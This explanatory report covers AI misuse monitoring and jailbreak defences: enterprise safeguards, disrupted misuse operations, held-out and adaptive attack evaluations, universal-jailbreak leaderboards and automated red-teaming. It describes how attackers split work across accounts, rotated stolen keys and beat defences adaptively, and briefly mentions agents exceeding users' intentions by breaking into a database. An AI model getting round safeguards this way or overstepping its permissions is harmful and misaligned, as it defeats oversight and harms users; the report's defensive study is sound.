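Many banks, law firms and health companies could not accept this. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which entered public testing in November 2026, is a compromise. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes how customers can keep the conversations in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic across sessions and accounts, looking for attempts to develop biological or offensive cyber capabilities and for signs that someone has stolen the customer's credentials. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the systems can also detect agents that exceed their users' intentions, for example by breaking into an internal database.

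When the system finds a suspicious pattern, it creates an alert called a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team then reviews the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic, as Abdullahi (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*. Anthropic gave no detection or false alarm rates when it announced the system, so its effectiveness is unknown.

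In August, OpenAI previewed a similar system in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Automated checks examine related interactions together, and OpenAI staff receive only the category and severity of an alert. OpenAI can use this information to decide whether to act against the customer, who may appeal and choose to share the conversations as evidence.

Letting customers investigate their own alerts makes sense for a stolen password or a runaway agent, because the customer is the victim and wants the misuse to stop. It works less well if the customer is responsible for the misuse. The system is offered only to eligible organisations, so much depends on how well Anthropic vets them.

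### Two operations made of ordinary requests

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to look up suppliers, ask for quotes and write tender documents. Anthropic says each request seemed mundane, and purchasing departments make similar ones.

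Taken together, the requests revealed an effort to buy goods with civilian and military uses, some of them European, through intermediaries in mainland China and Hong Kong. The emails to suppliers hid who would use the goods. The manager's briefings to a director, also written with Claude, described the purchases as a way to evade European trade controls. The user had connected through a virtual private network to get around Anthropic's ban on access from Russia.

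The other operation was a network of more than 20 dating apps run by a studio in China. The studio presented the apps as fully human, but Claude played more than 4,700 invented people, who talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. The studio's instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange showed the deception or how the studio made money from it.

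The evidence outside the conversations was clearer. The studio used many throwaway organisations, most of them linked to Chinese proxy networks (intermediary servers that hide where traffic comes from). Its developer documents described a feature that changed the app's interface while an app store was reviewing it. Anthropic says general checks for account abuse often disrupt accounts like these.

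Those checks detect the attackers' habits rather than a feature the harm always has. A fraudster with one well-established account and no proxy could run the same deception without matching the pattern. In the procurement case, by contrast, the combined documents described the harmful plan itself, and the manager could not easily have avoided that while still using Claude for all of the work.

These are also only the operations that Anthropic found. Its report gives examples of useful signals, but it cannot show what share of operations escaped detection.

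### Misuse that still goes undetected

Attackers can divide their work among accounts, as an Iranian user did with 16 single-person organisations. Anthropic reports that Claude refused nine out of ten of this user's openly malicious requests, but that its safeguards were less consistent when the user broke the work into smaller sessions. The company can sometimes link such accounts through shared infrastructure, but it has less information when an attacker also uses other companies' models. The dating studio used other companies' models for images and suggested replies, and Anthropic had to share its findings with those companies so that they could act too.

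Enterprise Frontier Safeguards may similarly miss a harmful project spread across several customers. Each customer's conversations stay in that customer's storage, so each part of the project could look harmless on its own.

Privacy rules limit how long conversations stay available to a monitor. If a company deletes ordinary conversations after 30 days, someone who asks one question a month will rarely have two questions on record at once. Keeping data longer would help catch slower projects, but would also expose more of what honest users write. Some attackers use privacy protections to avoid monitoring. One platform in the misuse report gave virologists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it, and hid their conversations by using a service that kept no data.

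Stolen credentials make the record misleading as well as incomplete. In a month-long campaign against European political organisations, a French-speaking hacktivist rotated among stolen keys, so the malicious requests blended in with those of each key's legitimate owner.

Some attacks finish before the evidence accumulates. In one extortion case, the attackers went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Even a prompt ban may not keep someone out. The operator of the virology platform regained access within days. A ban also cannot undo earlier help. An engineer used Claude to build a phone surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service, and closing the account did not stop the finished system because it runs on local models.

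Cases are hardest when honest work produces the same pattern. A virologist's requests all come from one research project, so they are not independent evidence, just as repeated false alarms about a security researcher are not. Multiplying the odds with each request, as if it were independent evidence, could make an honest scientist look guilty.

Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable dual-use potential. In two of its biology case studies, researchers were redesigning toxins that could become either medicines or poisons. The company's classifier allowed most of this work by design, because it targets known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not claim that these scientists intended harm, and reading the whole project did not settle whether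 they did.

It concludes that safe access to such capabilities will require programmes for trusted users that gather evidence about the account and the institution behind it. Scientists outside recognised institutions might then find it hard to get help that their colleagues receive.

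## How defences fare against attacks they were not built on

Developers often report that a defence works on held-out attacks, meaning attacks they did not use to build or tune it. The term can cover anything from new examples of a known attack to attacks by an expert who has studied the defence for weeks. A good result against the first kind does little to predict how the defence will perform against the second.

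### Five kinds of held-out test

A test can be new to a defence in five ways:

1. It uses new examples of an attack that the defence has already trained on.
2. It uses a different family of attack, such as translation when the defence trained on encoded requests.
3. It uses an adaptive attack, which someone designed or optimised against this particular defence.
4. It asks for a different category of harm, such as fraud when the defence trained on weapons.
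5. It takes place in a different setting, such as a long conversation or an agent that uses tools.

Whether a new disguise or a new harm is the harder test depends on what the defence learned from. A detector that has learned to recognise role-play may catch it whatever the user asks for, so a new disguise is harder for it than a new harm. Circuit breakers learn from harmful answers, so a new harm is the harder test for them. To test whether a defence generalises, researchers should hold out some types of whatever it learned from, either disguises or harms.

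The table gives the best evidence for each mechanism. A dash means that the experiments behind that row give no clear result.

| Defence | New examples | New family | Adaptive attack | New harm | New setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Training on past-tense rewordings stopped them on new requests | Many disguises still work | Optimised strings often beat small models | – | Small models often fail in multi-turn conversations |
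| Adversarial training | R2D2 blocks most GCG attacks | R2D2 often fails when a model rewrites the request | R2D2 withstood new GCG searches, but the "purple" models failed a similar test | – | – |
| Prompt detectors | Near-perfect scores | Much weaker on some new datasets | JBShield failed, and its replacement did better | – | Google's probe handled very long prompts but missed 26.3% of multi-turn attacks |
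| Circuit breakers | Not applicable, as training uses no attacks | Attack success fell in every test | Optimised embeddings always succeeded | Depends on similarity to the training harms | Weaker in multi-turn conversations |
| Classifiers and cascades | One added classifier blocked a known technique over 99% of the time | Blocked over 95% of attempts, together with the chat model | Red-teamers found few serious vulnerabilities, but did find some | Self-assessment caught most fraud without training on fraud | Miss projects split across conversations |
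| Unlearning (RMU) | – | Jailbreaks written by hand can reach the knowledge | Retraining recovers most of it | – | – |
| Filtered training data | Not applicable | – | Resisted 10,000 steps of retraining | Covers only the subject removed | Fails when the user supplies the information |

The defences in the first three rows learn mainly from requests. They do best on familiar attacks and lose much of their protection when requests are disguised in a new way. Circuit breakers and classifiers that check the answer keep more of their protection. Adaptive attackers have had some success against almost every defence, though they had to work much harder against some than others. The attackers also had different levels of access, since optimising embeddings or retraining a model requires its weights.

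### Low averages and repeated attempts

Even on the right kind of test, a low attack success rate can mislead. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p = 1%, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. A defence with that rate protects poorly against someone who runs an automated attack overnight, even though it stops most people who try only once.

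Real attempts are seldom independent. If 1% of requests always get through and the rest never do, the average success rate is 1%, and 200 attempts at one randomly chosen request also have a 1% chance of success. If half of the requests have a 2% chance on each attempt and the rest have none, the average is still 1%, but the chance of success over 200 attempts is 49%. Differences between requests therefore make repetition less effective than the formula for independent attempts suggests.

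Attackers who learn from their failures become more effective as they keep trying. A developer can counter this by suspending accounts that set off several alarms.

Gray Swan's November 2026 contest provides a check on the formula. Participants made about 1,260 attempts each on average. At the contest's success rate of 2.8%, nearly everyone would have succeeded at least once if the attempts had been independent and evenly spread among participants, but only about one in four did. Many people probably gave up after a few tries, and skill probably varied widely among the rest.

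Averaging over different attacks causes another problem, because attackers can choose which one to use. If a defence stops 99 attacks completely and always fails against one other, its average attack success rate is 1%, but anyone who knows the remaining attack gets through every time. For m attacks with success rates r₁, …, rₘ, researchers should therefore report both

average = (r₁ + … + rₘ) / m and worst case = max(r₁, …, rₘ)

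One attack can succeed much more often than the average against the same defence. With circuit breakers on the Mistral model, PAIR's success rate was more than twice the average across attacks.

An average also cannot distinguish a hundred attacks that each unlock one question from one universal jailbreak that unlocks a hundred.

### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

Many published tests of a new defence use a fixed set of attack prompts. *AlcaTRAz* (Reš, Kaška and colleagues, 2026) is unusually clear about what such a test can show. Its defence inserts punctuation at chosen points in each prompt before it reaches the model. Many jailbreaks depend on exact wording and stop working after small changes, while a harmless question usually stays readable.

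A genetic algorithm chose where to insert the marks and which ones to use. It started with 50 random rules, kept those that led to the least harmful answers, recombined and altered them, and repeated this for 105 generations. The final rule can be applied to any model because it changes only the text.

The researchers tested the defence on 33 open models with 22 types of attack. A judge model scored each answer from 0, for no help, to 10, for full compliance. The most common score under attack fell from 10 to 2, while the average score for answers to harmless questions fell only from 8.62 to 8.35. Some attacks still led to very harmful answers.

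Reš and colleagues distinguish attackers who do not know about the defence, those who know that some such defence exists, and those who know the exact rule and can optimise against it. Their experiments cover only the first group. The researchers claim no robustness against attackers who know the rule, and recommend the defence as one layer among several. This limitation is serious for a fixed rule, because anyone who obtained it could work out in advance how it would change a prompt. Testing another 22 fixed attacks would not show whether the defence withstands such an attacker.

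*TERM* has a similar limitation, though the defence works inside the model. It monitors how the model's attention heads draw on earlier tokens. Attention entropy is high when the model draws on many tokens about equally and low when it concentrates on a few. TERM measures this entropy while the model reads the prompt and again as it writes. If the entropy rises and stays high, the defence multiplies one layer's contribution to recent representations by

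ω = 1 − β · C

where C, between 0 and 1, is the accumulated signal and β sets the strength of the response. The method does not let ω fall below −1. If β were 2, a weak signal of 0.1 would leave 80% of the layer's contribution, and a strong signal of 0.6 would reverse its direction and keep a fifth of its size.

TERM relies on an entropy signal rather than a list of disguises or a representation of harm. When its designers plotted how Llama-3.1-8B represented prompts from seven families of attack, the families occupied different regions, and some overlapped with harmless prompts. They acknowledge that a three-dimensional plot cannot establish whether the families share a direction in the full space. They also say that the entropy signal does not label anything as harmful, so it is unclear why it should persist in other kinds of attack.

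On one of the three main models, TERM stopped an average of 97% of attacks from the seven families. An average of 97% is possible even if one family succeeds 21% of the time, provided the other six never succeed. The researchers gave the defended and undefended models the same prompts, which makes the comparison fair but means the prompts were not optimised against the defence.

In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported that adaptive attacks got past twelve published defences. For most of these, attack success rates had been near zero in the original evaluations.

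A defence may withstand an adaptive attack only because the attack was weak. JBShield withstood its developers' adaptive attacks, but not a stronger one that Derya and Sunar built. A useful evaluation report therefore states what the attackers knew, how many attempts they made and what resources they had. Ideally, the attackers also have no stake in the defence.

### What it costs to break a deployed model

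FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compares companies' models on the same attacks and estimates the cost of breaking each model. The researchers assembled 67 building blocks for attacks, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. They usually rewrote what they found, because companies tend to patch exact prompts that circulate widely.

The building blocks combine into more than 100 million possible attacks. The researchers drew 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together 500 more. The researchers used 360 harmful requests, divided equally among chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Half asked for dangerous technical details without stating a purpose, and the other half were more general but openly harmful.

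Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers narrowed the field in three stages, treating each combination of attack, model and domain separately:

1. They tried each attack on eight requests per domain and kept it if it worked on at least four.
2. They tried the survivors on 24 other requests in the same domain and kept those that worked on at least half.
3. They ran the remaining attacks on all 72 requests in the domain. An attack that worked on at least 75% counted as a universal jailbreak.

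An attack that works on 75% of requests has about a 3% chance of failing the first stage through bad luck, so the screening discards few attacks this effective.

An answer counted as a successful attack only if three automatic graders agreed that it complied, addressed the request and contained at least half of the harmful points in a rubric. The team checked the graders against human labels for 600 answers. They wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. If they missed successes at that rate for every attack, an attack that really worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and would not count as universal. The totals are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

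| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The estimates assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay. The expert found far more jailbreaks than random search did, but the two methods' success rates were almost perfectly correlated across the two weaker models and five domains. Cheap random testing may therefore be enough to show a developer where its safeguards are weakest.

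Zero successes in 1,000 random attacks is strong evidence that universal jailbreaks of this type are rare, but it doesn't show that there are none. With 95% confidence, they make up less than about 0.4% of the 100 million combinations, which could still be several hundred thousand.

The test also leaves out agents and attacks that adjust to a model's responses. Timm and colleagues say such adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the strongest models. The test mostly measures resistance to new combinations of public techniques. A model that fails is certainly weak, since other companies already use defences that stop these attacks, but one that passes may still be vulnerable to a more patient attacker. FAR.AI also makes this point in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, calling the result a floor.

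In these results, protection against one harm also did not extend to others. Ten of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks for biological threats on the earlier Grok 4.3, but none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, the experts found one for every system they tested. The answers they obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

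The experts looked for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two leading models released six months apart. They found one for the first model in ten minutes using a publicly known attack, but needed more than seven hours and a new attack for the second. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

Xander Davies, who works on these tests, reports in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that one model took about five hours to break on biological misuse but about ten minutes on other kinds of harm. Recent models from different companies took from 30 minutes to five hours.

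Davies calls time a rough measure. It depends on who is attacking and partly on luck, though differences of thirtyfold or fortyfold are too large to attribute to luck. The institute's attackers have also become more sophisticated as defences improved, so the seven-hour result may understate the progress.

More capable models were not much harder to break. In a contest the institute ran with Gray Swan, a model's score on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in its robustness (R² = 0.097). Davies attributes most of the improvement to companies' targeted investment in extra classifiers and training.

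The model's general ability and the company's overall resources can't explain the gap between five hours and ten minutes, because both were the same in each case. Protection was strong for the harm the company had chosen to defend against and weak elsewhere. However, the UK AI Security Institute points out that harms with few legitimate uses may be easier to block without causing over-refusal, so biology may have been easier to defend as well as better funded.

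### Automated red teaming

Expert hours are expensive, and Anthropic has been trying to replace them. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method that could find jailbreaks for its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal on October 6, almost three months early. Anthropic compared an automated system with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers between April 20 and September 11.

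The system, called Anvil and built on Claude, found more severe jailbreaks than the human participants in 23 of 24 comparisons and equalled them in the other, according to *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026) by the Chinese technology news outlet 智东西. It did so within 48 hours, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026). In one of the bounties, people worked for 430 hours over more than seven weeks. They found a high-severity jailbreak for one of the eight test questions and weaker ones for three others.

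智东西 reports that Anvil also got past the safeguards in all 24 combinations of task and model in cybersecurity tests, taking between half an hour and three and a half hours for each.

These results make it less reassuring when a bug bounty finds few vulnerabilities. Red-teamers found only one high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's probe-based cascade, but their time and tools limited what they could find. An attacker with a capable automated system might find more. Most outsiders don't have such a system yet, but defenders cannot count on that for long.

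Anthropic can use a system like Anvil to find weaknesses before it releases a model, and repeat the search after each repair. But if it trains its classifiers on Anvil's attacks, Anvil's later attacks will increasingly resemble the training examples. To find out whether the repairs work more generally, Anthropic will still need attacks from other people or a differently built system.

Anthropic has also found its own misuse classifiers inadequate. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by the company's chief executive, sets out steps to slow down and to strengthen safety work, including a pause in the general release of new frontier models until the classifiers improve. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the explanation that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models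 require". The aim is for safeguards to keep up with the pace of development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

A classifier that was good enough for one model can be inadequate for the next, even if its error rate stays the same. If the new model's answers are twice as useful to an attacker, the classifier has to let through half as many to keep the expected harm the same.

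### Separating the target from the budget

The leaderboard does not establish that targeting the harm works, because Anthropic and OpenAI, which both use classifiers that look for dangerous content, have also spent more on safeguards of every kind. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences, which Anthropic deployed in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. The UK AI Security Institute credits safety training, real-time monitoring, and faster discovery and repair of universal jailbreaks. Repairing individual jailbreaks is a response to attacks, so the best-defended models target both the attack and the harm.

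A controlled comparison would use two copies of the same model, with one defence trained on examples of attacks and the other on examples of harmful answers. Both defences would have the same amount of training data and computation and the same number of layers. Equally skilled attackers with equal budgets would then test each defence, and the tests would include new disguises for harmful requests and new kinds of harm. Several experiments control for some of these factors.

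Kim and colleagues used a fixed definition of harm in their experiment with the word "purple". Training failed as a defence, but searching the answer for the word worked. A larger computing budget cannot explain this, because a text search takes almost no computation. The result is strong evidence for checking the outcome, but only when a computer can apply the definition of harm without error.

The comparison between circuit breakers and R2D2 is closer to real use. On Mistral models, circuit breakers gave better protection on average and needed far less computation, so a larger computing budget does not explain their advantage. But the training data and the starting models differed, and either could account for part of the gap.

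Zou and colleagues trained probes on the same text as their circuit breakers, and the two gave broadly similar protection. This suggests that the target and data matter more than the mechanism, but it does not separate the effect of the target from that of the data.

Yuan and colleagues' comparison of refusal training with safe completions comes closest to changing only what the defence targets. However, it used ordinary traffic, so it did not test resistance to a determined attacker.

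In a working product, the layers also supply one another with data. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's self-assessment has helped the company improve its other classifiers. Testing the finished system with self-assessment switched off would therefore understate its contribution, because the other classifiers would keep those improvements.
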